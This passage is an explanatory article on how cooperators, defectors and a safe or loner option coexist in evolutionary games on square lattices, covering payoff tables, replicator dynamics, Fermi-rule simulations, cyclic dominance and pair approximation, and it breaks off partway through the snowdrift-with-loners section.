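# Coexistence of cooperation, defection and a safe option in evolutionary games on square lattices

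## The games, the lattice and the method of comparing neighbours

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when more successful individuals attract more imitators or leave more offspring. It began in the 1970s with work on animal conflict. Biologists, economists and physicists now use it to study how cooperation can survive among individuals who would gain by exploiting one another. In the simplest models, two players meet, each follows a fixed strategy, and a table gives the payoff to each. A strategy becomes common when the players who use it earn more and others copy them, without anyone studying the table or planning ahead.

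Most such models have two strategies. A cooperator gives up some payoff to produce a benefit that the partner shares, and a defector takes the benefit without contributing. Some models add a third strategy, a safe option, which gives the player who chooses it the same payoff whatever the partner does. *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt* (Takesue, 2024) gives the example of climate change, where some people work on the shared problem and others move away from the places at risk, neither contributing to that work nor free riding on it.

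Which of the three strategies survive depends heavily on who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the three strategies almost never survive together in the two-player games with a safe option. On a square lattice, where players meet and copy only their neighbours, all three often persist, through more than one mechanism. The best known is cyclic dominance, in which defectors replace cooperators, the safe option replaces defectors, and cooperators replace the safe option. "Coexistence" here means a lasting state in which all three strategies keep shares well above what random mutation alone would supply.

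### Three dilemmas with two strategies

Four payoffs define a symmetric game between cooperators and defectors. Two cooperators each earn *R* (the reward), and two defectors each earn *P*. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns *T* (the temptation) and the cooperator earns *S* (the sucker's payoff). *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) gives the orderings that separate the three standard dilemmas: *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* for the prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* for the snowdrift game, and *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* for the stag hunt.

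In the prisoner's dilemma a cooperator pays a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the payoffs to the player named in each row are these:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each earns 0 instead of the 2 they would have earned by both cooperating.

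The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home adds 3 to each driver's payoff, and clearing the road subtracts 2 in total. Both drivers get home if at least one of them shovels. They split the loss if both shovel, while a driver who shovels alone bears all of it.

| Snowdrift game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
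| Defect | 3 | 0 |

The only change from the first table is that a cooperator who meets a defector now earns 1. This is more than the 0 from mutual defection, so a player's best choice is the opposite of the partner's. If the cost rises above the benefit, this payoff becomes negative and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Here half the stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth 0.4.

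| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | 1 | 0 |
| Hunt hare (defect) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best choice is now the same as the partner's. In this common version, *T* and *P* are equal, so the hare hunter is already a safe player in the sense above. A three-strategy game can therefore contain a stag hunt. Without the defectors, players choose between a joint project that needs a partner and a modest payoff they can get alone.

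### Replicator dynamics and stable equilibria

Theorists usually describe change in a well-mixed population by replicator dynamics. If *x* is a strategy's share of the population, *f* its average payoff and *F* the average payoff of everyone, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *F*).

A strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average and declines when it earns less. With two strategies, and *x* for the share of cooperators, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub>). The sign of the payoff difference determines whether cooperators spread or decline. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cooperator earns 2*x* − (1 − *x*) on average and a defector earns 3*x*. The difference is −1 at every value of *x*, so cooperators die out.

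In the snowdrift game the difference is 1 − 2*x*. Cooperators increase when they make up less than half of the population and decrease when they make up more, so their share settles at one half. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give the general equilibrium share as 1 − *c*/(2*b* − *c*), where *b* is the benefit and *c* the full cost of the job. They add that players still do poorly in this mixture. In the example, the average payoff is 1.5 at equilibrium, against 2 if everyone cooperated.

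In the stag hunt, the difference has the opposite sign. It is *x* − 0.4, so stag hunters increase if they start above 40 per cent and disappear if they start below. A population at exactly 40 per cent would stay there, but even a tiny disturbance would push it towards all stag or all hare, the two stable states.

Here, an equilibrium is stable if a population pushed slightly away from it stays close and then returns. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call this asymptotic stability, and they call the set of starting points that lead to the equilibrium its basin of attraction. The snowdrift mixture attracts every population with both strategies. In the stag hunt, the unstable point at 40 per cent separates two basins. According to the review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a mixture is stable if the cooperators' advantage shrinks as cooperators become more common, and unstable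 if it grows.

With three strategies, the state of the population is a point in a triangle. The corners are the pure states, each edge is one of the two-strategy games, and the interior holds every state in which all three strategies are present. The population can rest in the interior only where all three strategies earn the same payoff, and that resting point must be stable to last. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy that disappears cannot return, because nobody is left to copy.

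### What a safe player leaves for the partner

Safe options look alike from the side of the player who takes them. They differ in what they do to the other player.

| Safe option | Player's own payoff | Cooperating partner gets | Defecting partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loner | A small fixed amount | The same amount | The same amount |
| Exiter | A small fixed amount | Nothing | Nothing |
| Individual solution | The benefit minus a private cost | The benefit minus the full cost of the job | Nothing |

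A loner cancels the game, and both players receive the same small payoff. An exiter receives the payoff, but the partner gets nothing. A player with an individual solution solves the problem only for themselves, at a cost between those of cooperating together and cooperating alone. A partner who cooperates must then do the whole job alone.

The last two columns determine how a newcomer fares. A single cooperator in a population of loners earns the same as they do, so copying neither favours nor eliminates it, and a second cooperator nearby is enough to put it ahead. Among exiters, a single cooperator earns nothing while the exiters collect the safe payoff. Among players with individual solutions, it earns something, but less than they do. Cooperators therefore need other cooperators to interact with before they can spread against exiters or individual solutions, as in a stag hunt, and a lattice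 affects how easily they find each other.

### How the simulation runs

On a lattice there is no simple equation for the shares, so researchers run simulations. In Takesue's procedure, which is typical, the players occupy the squares of an *L* × *L* grid. The grid's edges wrap around, so a player at the right-hand end of a row is a neighbour of the player at the left-hand end. Every player therefore has four neighbours: above, below, left and right. Each player starts with a randomly assigned strategy.

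The program then repeats one small step. It picks a player at random and picks one of that player's four neighbours at random. Both play the game with all four of their own neighbours, and each adds up the four payoffs. The first player then copies the second player's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule:

probability of copying = 1 / [1 + exp((own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/*K*)].

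*K* is the noise. When it is close to zero, a player always copies a neighbour who earned more and never copies one who earned less. When it is large, copying is close to a coin toss. At *K* = 0.1, a player has about a 98 per cent chance of copying a neighbour who earned 0.4 more, a 73 per cent chance of copying one who earned 0.1 more, and a 27 per cent chance of copying one who earned 0.1 less. Perc and Szolnoki point out that any noise above zero lets worse strategies spread occasionally, which can represent errors of judgment or unpredictable swings in payoffs.

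Many authors write the same rule with β = 1/*K* and call β the intensity of selection. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) gives the conversion explicitly, equating *K* = 0.1 with β = 10. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on the Fermi rule as doubling β, so two simulations with the same *K* are equally noisy only if their payoffs are on a similar scale. Players here add up their four payoffs. If they averaged them instead, every difference would be a quarter as large, and the same *K* would mean four times the noise.

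Takesue also includes mutation, in which a player ignores its neighbours and adopts a random strategy with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In each Monte Carlo step, the unit of time in which each player has on average one chance to change strategy, a 120 × 120 grid of 14,400 players has between one and two mutations on average. Mutation prevents a strategy from disappearing permanently by chance. Mutation alone can also maintain a strategy at a share of a few players in ten thousand, so a share that small is not evidence of coexistence.

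The program discards the early steps, which still depend on the random starting state. Takesue lets the lattice settle for 200,000 Monte Carlo steps, averages each strategy's share over the next 20,000, and reports the mean of four such runs, using grids of up to 600 × 600 where it seemed necessary to check the effect of size. Other recent work, such as *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), uses nearly the same procedure with β = 10 on a 200 × 200 grid.

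The long relaxation is needed because, as Szabó and Fáth explain, fluctuations grow and the system takes longer and longer to settle close to the point where a strategy dies out. In a short run, a slow extinction can then look like survival. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, raise this objection against an influential earlier survey of lattice games, which used 48 time steps on a 51 × 51 grid. Their tests showed that grids of that size need well over a thousand steps.

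### What the lattice does with two strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can survive on a lattice even when they would die out in a well-mixed population, which is usually explained by clustering. In the simplified version that many simulations use, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a defector gets *b* (slightly more than 1) from each cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. Along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, each border cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector across the border has one and earns only *b*, so the cooperators advance.

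Cooperators do not advance everywhere, though. A single defector inside cooperative territory earns 4*b*, while the cooperators next to it earn 3. Once it has converted a neighbour, the two defectors earn 3*b* each, still more than any cooperator beside them. Cooperators have the advantage along straight borders but lose it to defectors along ragged ones. The online tutorial EvoLudo, which uses a somewhat different copying rule, shows both effects in a single run. The run starts with a broad stripe of cooperators in conditions where they can barely survive. The stripe widens at first, but its edges become irregular as it grows, and defectors break in. Small compact clusters of cooperators remain and wander through the defectors' territory. Some grow and split in two, while others shrink and disappear.

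Szabó and Fáth report that on the four-neighbour lattice with the Fermi rule and *K* = 0.4, cooperators die out once *b* exceeds about 1.073. They therefore survive only if the temptation to defect is at most about 7 per cent above the reward for cooperating. The limit on *b* falls to 1 both when the noise *K* goes to zero and when it becomes very large, so moderate noise is best for cooperators. At *b* = 1.03 they survive only for *K* between about 0.08 and 1.15. The common choice of *K* = 0.1 is near the lower end of that range.

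These figures help reconcile two conflicting claims in the literature. Doebeli and Hauert call it an unambiguous conclusion that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues simulated a grid of payoff values across the whole range of two-strategy games and found that the benefit practically disappears, except under one deterministic rule in which every player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff. Cooperators do survive on lattices under noisy copying, but only in a narrow strip of games at the very edge of the prisoner's dilemma, which barely shows up in a survey of the full range of payoffs.

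In the snowdrift game, a lattice often leaves fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population would, even though the game seems more favourable to them than the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so compact clusters do not last. A group of cooperators raises the payoff of adjacent defectors more than its own, and its members switch to defection. In EvoLudo's simulations, cooperators form thin, branching filaments rather than the solid patches seen in the prisoner's dilemma, and the filaments vanish when cooperating deducts enough from a player's payoff.

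Whether space helps or hurts cooperators in this game, and by how much, depends on two choices the researcher makes. One is the copying rule. Early studies disagreed on the direction of the effect, and *Evolutionary game theory* attributes the disagreement to the rules they used. On an eight-neighbour lattice with *R* = 1, *P* = 0 and *S* = 2 − *T*, space helps cooperators up to a temptation *T* of about 1.7 if players always copy the best neighbour. If they copy with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, space begins to hurt cooperators at a *T* of about 1.15.

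The other choice is which well-mixed model to compare the lattice with. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, observe that two players who compare payoffs on a lattice have also just played each other, whereas in standard replicator dynamics they have not. This puts cooperators at a disadvantage, because they give a benefit to the rivals they are compared with. If the well-mixed model includes this meeting, with *k* partners per player, the equilibrium share of cooperators falls from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r*(*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1), where *r* = *c*/(2*b* − *c*). For the snowdrift table above, *r* is one half, so with four partners the share drops from one half to one sixth, even without a lattice. Hauert and Miękisz then simulated a four-neighbour lattice and found fewer cooperators than the standard equation predicts when costs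 are high, but more than the adjusted equation predicts at any cost. Clustering therefore helps cooperators in the snowdrift game, but the lattice also keeps them in constant contact with their own competitors, which hurts them. Studies of three-strategy games normally compare their lattices with the standard equation, and by that measure space often hurts cooperators.

Roca and colleagues found that lattices help cooperators in the stag hunt under every copying rule they tried. They explain this by the difference between cooperators' share of the whole population and their share of a given player's neighbourhood. Suppose stag hunters need a 40 per cent share to prosper but make up only 35 per cent of the population. When everyone meets everyone, they all do worse than the hare hunters and disappear. On a lattice, some will by chance have mostly stag hunters as neighbours, and these local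 groups can survive and grow. The same reasoning gives the opposite result in the snowdrift game. Because cooperators' local share is above their overall share, the strategies reach a balance while cooperators are still scarce overall.

The benefit is large with six or eight neighbours and small with four. On the four-neighbour lattice, no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. A newly converted cooperator at the edge of a group therefore tends to have only one cooperating neighbour, the one it copied, and is immediately vulnerable. Roca and colleagues saw little difference between the four-neighbour lattice and a random network in which everyone has four partners. *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, however, reports that full cooperation covers a larger region of stag hunt payoffs on the square lattice than on the random network.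 Roca and colleagues' published comparison for the Fermi rule uses eight neighbours. Its results at β = 10 closely resemble their main results, and the effect weakens as the noise increases. In the setting that matters for the three-strategy games, four neighbours and β = 10, space seems likely to help stag hunters, though probably not by much.

### Counting cooperating neighbours

Rough arithmetic explains much of what happens in these simulations. On the four-neighbour lattice, a player's total payoff depends only on its own strategy and those of its four neighbours, so one can compare two adjacent players by counting the strategies around each. Let *n* be the number of a player's neighbours who cooperate.

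In a game where mutual cooperation yields 1, unreciprocated cooperation yields 0 and the safe option yields *s*, a cooperator with *n* cooperating neighbours earns *n* in total. A safe player earns 4*s* whatever its four neighbours play, so the cooperator earns more when *n* is greater than 4*s*.

| Position of the cooperator | *n* | Earns more than a safe neighbour if |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | Never |
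| In a pair | 1 | *s* is below 0.25 |
| In a 2 × 2 block | 2 | *s* is below 0.5 |
| On the straight edge of a large cluster | 3 | *s* is below 0.75 |

With the hare payoff from the stag hunt table, *s* is 0.4 and a safe player earns 1.6. A cooperator in a pair earns only 1, but each cooperator in a 2 × 2 block earns 2, which is more than any of its neighbours outside the block earn. Four cooperators are therefore enough to gain an advantage locally on the lattice, whereas in a well-mixed population cooperators would need to make up 40 per cent of all players before they could grow. If 35 per cent of the players on the lattice cooperate at random positions, about 44 per cent of those cooperators have two or more cooperating neighbours and so earn at least 2.

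The same table gives the thresholds for games in which a cooperator earns *R* from another cooperator and *S* from a safe player, if *s* is replaced by (*s* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*). Loners differ in that they give a cooperating partner as much as they keep, so a cooperator among loners does better than they do as soon as it has one cooperating neighbour, provided that mutual cooperation yields more than the loner's payoff.

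Hauert and Miękisz arrive at the same two numbers, 0.25 and 0.5, by a related count. In their model each player has four partners, who change at random at every step, so no cluster can form. They ask which state a finite stag hunt population occupies in the long run if players very rarely make mistakes. Everyone hunts stag if the hare is worth less than a quarter, everyone hunts hare if it is worth more than a half, and in between both states remain possible. Their proof covers only that model, not a lattice, where a block of cooperators stays together and keeps meeting the same neighbours.

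On the lattice, the thresholds are only a guide, partly because copying is noisy. At *s* = 0.24, a paired cooperator's payoff is only 0.04 higher than a safe neighbour's, and at β = 10 the neighbour copies it only about 60 per cent of the time. There should therefore be no abrupt change at exactly *s* = 0.25.

Cooperators in a block above the threshold earn more than their safe neighbours, but the block grows only through repeated attempts, most of which fail. In the 2 × 2 block with *s* = 0.4, a safe player beside the block almost always copies a member when it compares itself with one. The convert then has one cooperating neighbour and three safe ones, earns 1 against their 1.6, and will probably switch back. It stays a cooperator if the player next to it along the same face of the block converts before it switches back, because each of the two then has two cooperating neighbours. The copying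 probabilities give this a chance of roughly one in four, leaving out rarer events.

Defectors complicate the count further because real neighbourhoods are mixed. A cooperator that earns more than every safe player around it may still lose to a defector. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, a defector outside a 2 × 2 block has one cooperator as a neighbour and earns *b*, less than each member of the block earns. A defector in a notch of a less regular cluster may have two or three cooperating neighbours and earn 2*b* or 3*b*. Whether a cluster survives depends on its shape and on how many defectors are nearby, which a count for one pair of players doesn't include.

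Roca and colleagues tested a rule of thumb of this kind, due to Hauert, which estimates how cooperation will fare from whether a 3 × 3 cluster of cooperators can hold and grow. The rule works on the eight-neighbour lattice if players always copy the best neighbour. The outcome of a stag hunt then hardly depends on the initial share of cooperators, because a single cluster of the right shape will take over the grid. With probabilistic copying, the payoffs at which cooperators win depend on their initial share, so no single small cluster decides the outcome.

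## Loners in the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest way to add a safe option to the prisoner's dilemma is to let players decline to play. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with voluntary participation* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) adds such players, called loners, to the simplified prisoner's dilemma described above. A loner and anyone who meets one each earn σ, an amount between 0 and 1. This model is the standard example of coexistence through cyclic dominance.

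| Voluntary prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner is a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | σ |
| Defect | *b* | 0 | σ |
| Loner | σ | σ | σ |

The temptation *b* lies between 1 and 2. Szabó and Hauert fixed σ at 0.3 and the noise *K* at 0.1, and varied only *b*. Szabó and Fáth give the example of two workers who could take on a job together. If either declines, both find separate work for less pay.

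As Szabó and Fáth point out, the rock-paper-scissors cycle appears only at the borders between groups, where each player also collects payoffs from its other neighbours. The payoff table itself doesn't contain the cycle, because a loner always earns the same as the player it meets.

### The three invasions

Defectors replace cooperators by invading along ragged borders, as they do in the two-strategy game. In that game, when *K* = 0.1, cooperators are already close to extinction at *b* = 1.03.

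Loners replace defectors because defectors earn nothing from one another. A loner earns 1.2, 0.3 from each of its four neighbours. A defector with one loner and three defectors around it earns only 0.3, so if it compares itself with the loner it almost certainly becomes one. A single loner is therefore enough to start the invasion. But a defector that also has a cooperator next to it earns at least *b* + 0.3, which is always more than 1.2, so loners advance only where defectors have no cooperators left to exploit.

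Cooperators readily replace loners once two cooperators are neighbours. A cooperator with *n* cooperating neighbours and loners on the other sides earns *n* + 0.3(4 − *n*), which is 0.7*n* more than a loner. A lone cooperator therefore has no advantage, and is equally likely to disappear or to gain a cooperating neighbour first. Two neighbouring cooperators each earn 1.9 while a loner earns 1.2, and a loner that compares itself with one of them copies it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A loner that switches has at least one cooperating neighbour, the one it copied, so it also earns more than the remaining loners immediately. Invasion is therefore much easier than in the stag hunt, where a player that had just switched at the edge of a small block would probably switch back.

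A lone defector among loners also earns 1.2 and may gain a defecting neighbor by chance. But two adjacent defectors earn only 0.9 each, so they soon disappear.

### Why a well-mixed population returns to loners

In a well-mixed population the same three invasions occur, but only once. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners. A cooperator earns *x* + σ*z* on average, a defector *bx* + σ*z*, and a loner σ. Defectors earn (*b* − 1)*x* more than cooperators, which is above zero whenever there are any cooperators at all. The three payoffs can never be equal, so there is no equilibrium with all three strategies. (In the snowdrift game this step fails, because cooperators do better than defectors when they are scarce.)

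To see where the population goes instead, it helps to follow the share of cooperators among those who actually play, *f* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, used this variable to analyse a game for larger groups, and it works here too. Since defectors always earn more than cooperators, *f* can only fall. Replicator dynamics then gives the change in the share of loners as

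d*z*/d*t* = −*z*(1 − *z*)²[*bf* − (*b* − 1)*f*² − σ].

Loners decline when the expression in square brackets is positive and increase when it is negative. With *b* = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, the expression changes sign when *f* is about 0.22.

When nearly everyone is a loner and the few participants are nearly all cooperators, *f* is close to 1, and loners decline as they copy the cooperators. Defectors then spread, and *f* falls. Once fewer than about 22 per cent of participants cooperate, taking part earns a lower average payoff than staying out, and the loners recover. Because *f* never rises again, the loners keep increasing towards the whole population. The few remaining participants are by then almost all defectors, so the cycle could repeat only with a new supply of cooperators.

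A few cooperators can therefore draw the population far from the all-loner state, which makes it unstable, yet every population that starts with all three strategies ends there. Szabó and Fáth describe the state as attractive but unstable. Szabó and Hauert's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, an earlier version of the 2002 paper, reports the same outcome in a well-mixed population under the Fermi rule for any payoffs and starting shares.

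In larger groups, loners can keep all three strategies cycling without a lattice. In the public goods game that Hauert and colleagues studied, each contributed dollar grows to *r* dollars, which all *S* participants share equally, so the contributor gets back *r*/*S*. When many people stay out, groups are small. If *S* drops below *r*, a contributor gets back more than the dollar, cooperators recover, and the cycle starts again. Hauert and colleagues proved that for *r* above 2 the population circles forever around a mixture of all three strategies, while for *r* of 2 or less it always returns to all loners. A game between two players is a dilemma only if *r* is below 2, and loners can't make a pair any smaller without ending the game, so pairwise games need something else, such as a lattice, to keep the cycle going.

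### Coexistence on the square lattice

Szabó and Hauert simulated the game on a 400 × 400 lattice, and on lattices of up to 800 × 800 near the values of the temptation to defect, *b*, at which a strategy dies out. When *b* is below 1.0262, loners disappear because there are too few defectors for them to replace, leaving a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Above that value all three strategies persist.

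Loners can therefore survive just before the point at which cooperators would die out without them. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) reports the same ordering in a somewhat harsher game, where a cooperator who meets a defector loses *r*, the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its net benefit, and the defector earns 1 + *r*. Loners survive when *r* is above 0.016. Cooperators die out above *r* = 0.021 without loners, but survive up to *r* = 1 with them. At *r* = 0.4, where defectors would take over if there were no loners, the lattice settles at about 27 per cent cooperators, 23 per cent defectors and 50 per cent loners.

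Raising the temptation to defect increases only the defectors' payoff, yet the share of defectors falls and the share of loners rises. Szabó and Fáth explain this with a well-mixed model in which defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors and cooperators replace loners, each at a fixed rate. At equilibrium, each strategy's share is proportional to the rate at which the strategy it replaces takes over the third. If all three rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If defectors start to replace cooperators twice as fast, loners rise to a half and the other two fall to a quarter each. Faster defectors leave fewer cooperators to replace loners, and the loners then replace more defectors. The lattice has no such fixed rates, but its shares move in the same direction.

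Each square on the lattice keeps cycling from cooperator to defector to loner and back, but the overall share of each strategy stays almost constant because different parts of the lattice are at different stages of the cycle. While defectors are replacing cooperators in one patch, loners are replacing defectors in another and cooperators are replacing loners in a third. Players copy only their neighbours, so distant patches do not synchronise, and their fluctuations cancel out across thousands of patches.

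Whether all the strategies survive depends partly on how large the lattice is relative to the patches. In the basic rock-paper-scissors model on a square lattice, Szabó and Fáth report that the correlation between squares fades over a distance of about three squares. A 400 × 400 lattice therefore holds many independent patches, and their fluctuations largely cancel. A 10 × 10 lattice holds too few for this, and sometimes one strategy dies out by chance. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) likewise reports that the overall shares stop changing when the system has room for every combination of advancing fronts.

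Cooperators, defectors and loners form regions on the lattice, and each region constantly advances on one side and retreats on another. Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* describes small islands of defectors invading cooperators' territory while loners invade the defectors from behind. Cooperators then move back into the area the loners have taken. Those simulations used five-player groups, but the invasions follow the same order in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

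The borders tend to rotate around any point where all three regions meet, because each strategy invades the next. Smooth borders would form clear spirals. In ordinary simulations, random copying makes the borders so irregular that the spirals are hard to see, and isolated patches keep breaking off.

### How loners die out

As *b* falls towards 1.0262, the share of loners shrinks continuously to zero. Szabó and Hauert found that this decline belongs to a class called directed percolation. The name comes from water seeping down through porous rock, where a wet pore may wet the pores below it but a dry region cannot become wet by itself. An epidemic with no cases from outside works the same way, with time in place of depth. Each infected person may infect neighbours or recover, and once the last case is gone the disease cannot return.

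Here the loners spread like an infection, since every loner, apart from those present at the start, is a player who copied a neighbouring loner. Near the threshold, a patch of loners gains barely enough sites from defectors to offset those it loses to cooperators.

Processes of this type decline in the same way near extinction, even if they differ in almost every other detail. In two dimensions, the share falls roughly as the distance to the threshold raised to the power 0.58. Halving the distance leaves about two thirds of the loners, whereas a linear decline would leave half, so the final drop to zero is steeper. The public goods study measured an exponent of 0.58 for loners, with an uncertainty of 0.03. In the prisoner's dilemma without loners, Hauert and Szabó measured 0.57 for the extinction of cooperators.

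The two extinctions match even though cooperators die out against a uniform background of defectors, while loners die out among cooperators and defectors that constantly change places. According to Szabó and Fáth, the changing background doesn't matter because, averaged over large areas and long times, it gives loners the same chances of spreading and dying everywhere. The result applies to models without mutation, because mutation would keep supplying new loners and blur the threshold.

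### The same game on a random graph

To test how much the results depend on the lattice, Szabó and Hauert ran the game on random regular graphs, where each player still has four fixed partners but they can be anywhere in the population. All three strategies coexist on these graphs too, starting at *b* = 1.0386. The share of loners now rises linearly from zero as *b* increases, instead of following the steeper curve of directed percolation.

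The lattice and the random graph differ more above *b* = 1.485, where the whole population on the random graph begins to cycle together, with defectors, loners and cooperators taking turns as the most successful strategy. The swings grow as the temptation increases. The earlier version of the paper compares the two structures at *b* = 1.5. The shares of the three strategies became constant on a lattice of 360,000 players but kept cycling on a random graph of 500,000.

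The likely reason is that players are much farther apart on a lattice than in a random graph. On a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice, two players can be as much as 1,000 steps apart, and a wave of defection has to cross that distance one neighbour at a time. In a random graph with a million players and four partners each, about a dozen links connect a typical pair, so a surplus of defectors in one part of the population soon affects the rest, and the local cycles synchronize.

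When the temptation *b* is above about 1.82, the swings grow until one strategy disappears. One of the two remaining strategies then always replaces the other. Loners replace defectors if cooperators die out first, and defectors replace cooperators if loners die out first. At *b* = 1.9, with a million players, about 87 per cent of runs ended with only loners and 13 per cent with only defectors. (The earlier version gives *b* = 1.8 for these runs, which is below the extinction threshold, and the published paper corrects it to 1.9.) These proportions depend on the payoffs, the population size and the starting state.

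The random graph does even worse in the harsher game that Hauert and Szabó used. Global oscillations begin at *r* = 0.18 and extinctions at about 0.26, while on the lattice all three strategies survive up to *r* = 1. Rewiring 3 per cent of the lattice's links at random, which adds a few long-distance links, hardly changed the average shares but made the entire population oscillate above *r* = 0.24. So a small, fixed set of partners is enough for the three strategies to avoid the well-mixed outcome when the temptation is moderate, but when it is high they also need a layout that keeps distant regions from oscillating together.

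### What pair approximation can and cannot predict

Szabó and Hauert compared their simulations with pair approximation, a method more detailed than the well-mixed equations but less detailed than a full simulation. It tracks the share of each type of neighbouring pair, such as a cooperator next to a loner, rather than the share of each strategy. This captures some clustering, because it allows cooperators to be next to one another more often than their overall share would suggest.

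Whether a player copies a neighbour depends on eight players: the two being compared and the three other neighbours of each. Pair approximation estimates the probability of such a group from its pairs. For three players in a row, for example, it assumes that

*p*(C, D, L) = *p*(C, D) × *p*(D, L) / *p*(D).

In other words, if the middle player is a defector, knowing the strategy of the player on one side doesn't help predict the strategy of the player on the other. This is false on a square lattice, where going up, right, down and left leads back to the starting square, so two neighbours of the same player can also influence each other through a path that doesn't include that player. Large random graphs have very few such short loops, so the assumption is much more accurate there.

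The equations depend on the network only through the number of neighbours. This number is four in both structures, so the method gives the same predictions for both.

| Temptation *b* at which | Square lattice | Random regular graph | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loners begin to survive | 1.0262 | 1.0386 | 1.0485 |
| Global oscillations begin | Never | 1.485 | 1.467 |
| Strategies begin to die out | Never | About 1.82 | About 1.85 |

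The predictions closely match the results on the random graph, including the size of the oscillations. On the lattice, the method gives roughly the right average shares but wrongly predicts that they become unstable. For the basic rock-paper-scissors game, Szabó and Fáth report that the method correctly predicts a steady state when it tracks blocks of four or nine squares instead of pairs.

Pair approximation is much less accurate without loners. Hauert and Szabó found that it predicts cooperators die out at *r* = 0.29, but on the lattice they die out at *r* = 0.021. Near that point the surviving cooperators live in a few small, compact clusters, which pair approximation describes badly. With loners present, all three strategies are usually common, and the details of small clusters matter less.

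### Who benefits

In a well-mixed population everyone ends up with the loner's payoff of 0.3 per meeting. On the lattice the average payoff is higher, so the option to play benefits the population as a whole. Szabó and Hauert also found a gain on the random graph when the three strategies coexist, but it was noticeably smaller because random links make it harder for cooperators to cluster. Repeated cycles of cooperation don't guarantee a gain. In the well-mixed public goods game, Hauert and colleagues proved that all three strategies average exactly the loner's payoff over a full cycle.

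The population still earns much less than the 1 per meeting that full cooperation would bring. The shares reported for *r* = 0.4 give a rough upper limit on the average payoff. Each cooperator adds at most 1 per meeting to the total, whether the cooperator or a defector receives it, and everyone else adds at most 0.3. With 27 per cent cooperators, the average is at most 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.3, or about 0.49.

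Cooperators on the lattice earn considerably more on average than defectors, even though defectors keep replacing them. In a well-mixed population, such a difference would make cooperators spread. On the lattice, many cooperators are inside clusters, where they earn a lot but have no defecting neighbour who could copy them. Many defectors are among other defectors and earn almost nothing. Replacement happens only at the borders, where a defector often has several cooperators to exploit.

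The gain over loners also depends on a modest loner's payoff. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, set it at 0.8 in a pairwise game with eight neighbours and a different copying rule. All three strategies coexisted when the payoff for mutual cooperation was between 0.8 and about 0.86, but the population's average payoff was then lower than if everyone had been a loner. Mutual cooperation was so little better than staying out that even moderate losses to defectors cancelled the gain.

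## Loners in the snowdrift game

In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, defectors eliminate cooperators, and adding loners only replaces an all-defector population with an all-loner one. In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors form a stable mixture even without loners, so loners must compete with that mixture. In *Evolutionary snowdrift game with loners*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues studied how the option to opt out affects this mixture in a well-mixed population and on a square lattice.

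The payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1. The other payoffs between cooperators and defectors then depend only on the cost-to-reward ratio *r* = *c*/(2*b* − *c*), which is 0.5 for the two drivers in the snowdrift. A loner and its partner each receive *Q*, which lies between 0 and 1.

| Snowdrift game with loners | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner is a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
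| Cooperate | 1 | 1 − *r* | *Q* |
| Defect | 1 + *r* | 0 | *Q* |
| Loner | *Q* | *Q* | *Q* |

The journal version, *Evolutionary snowdrift game with an additional strategy in fully connected networks* (2007), has the same payoff rule but describes the third player as a "strongly persuasive character" who gets both sides to accept a fixed payment, rather than as someone who stays at home.

### When loners take over a well-mixed population

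Without loners, the population settles at the usual snowdrift mixture, with a share 1 − *r* of cooperators and *r* of defectors. A defector in it earns 1 + *r* from each cooperator and nothing from other defectors, which comes to (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*), or 1 − *r*², per encounter, and a cooperator earns the same. A newly arrived loner earns *Q*. The mixture therefore resists loners as long as 1 − *r*² is greater than *Q*, which means

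*r* < √(1 − *Q*).

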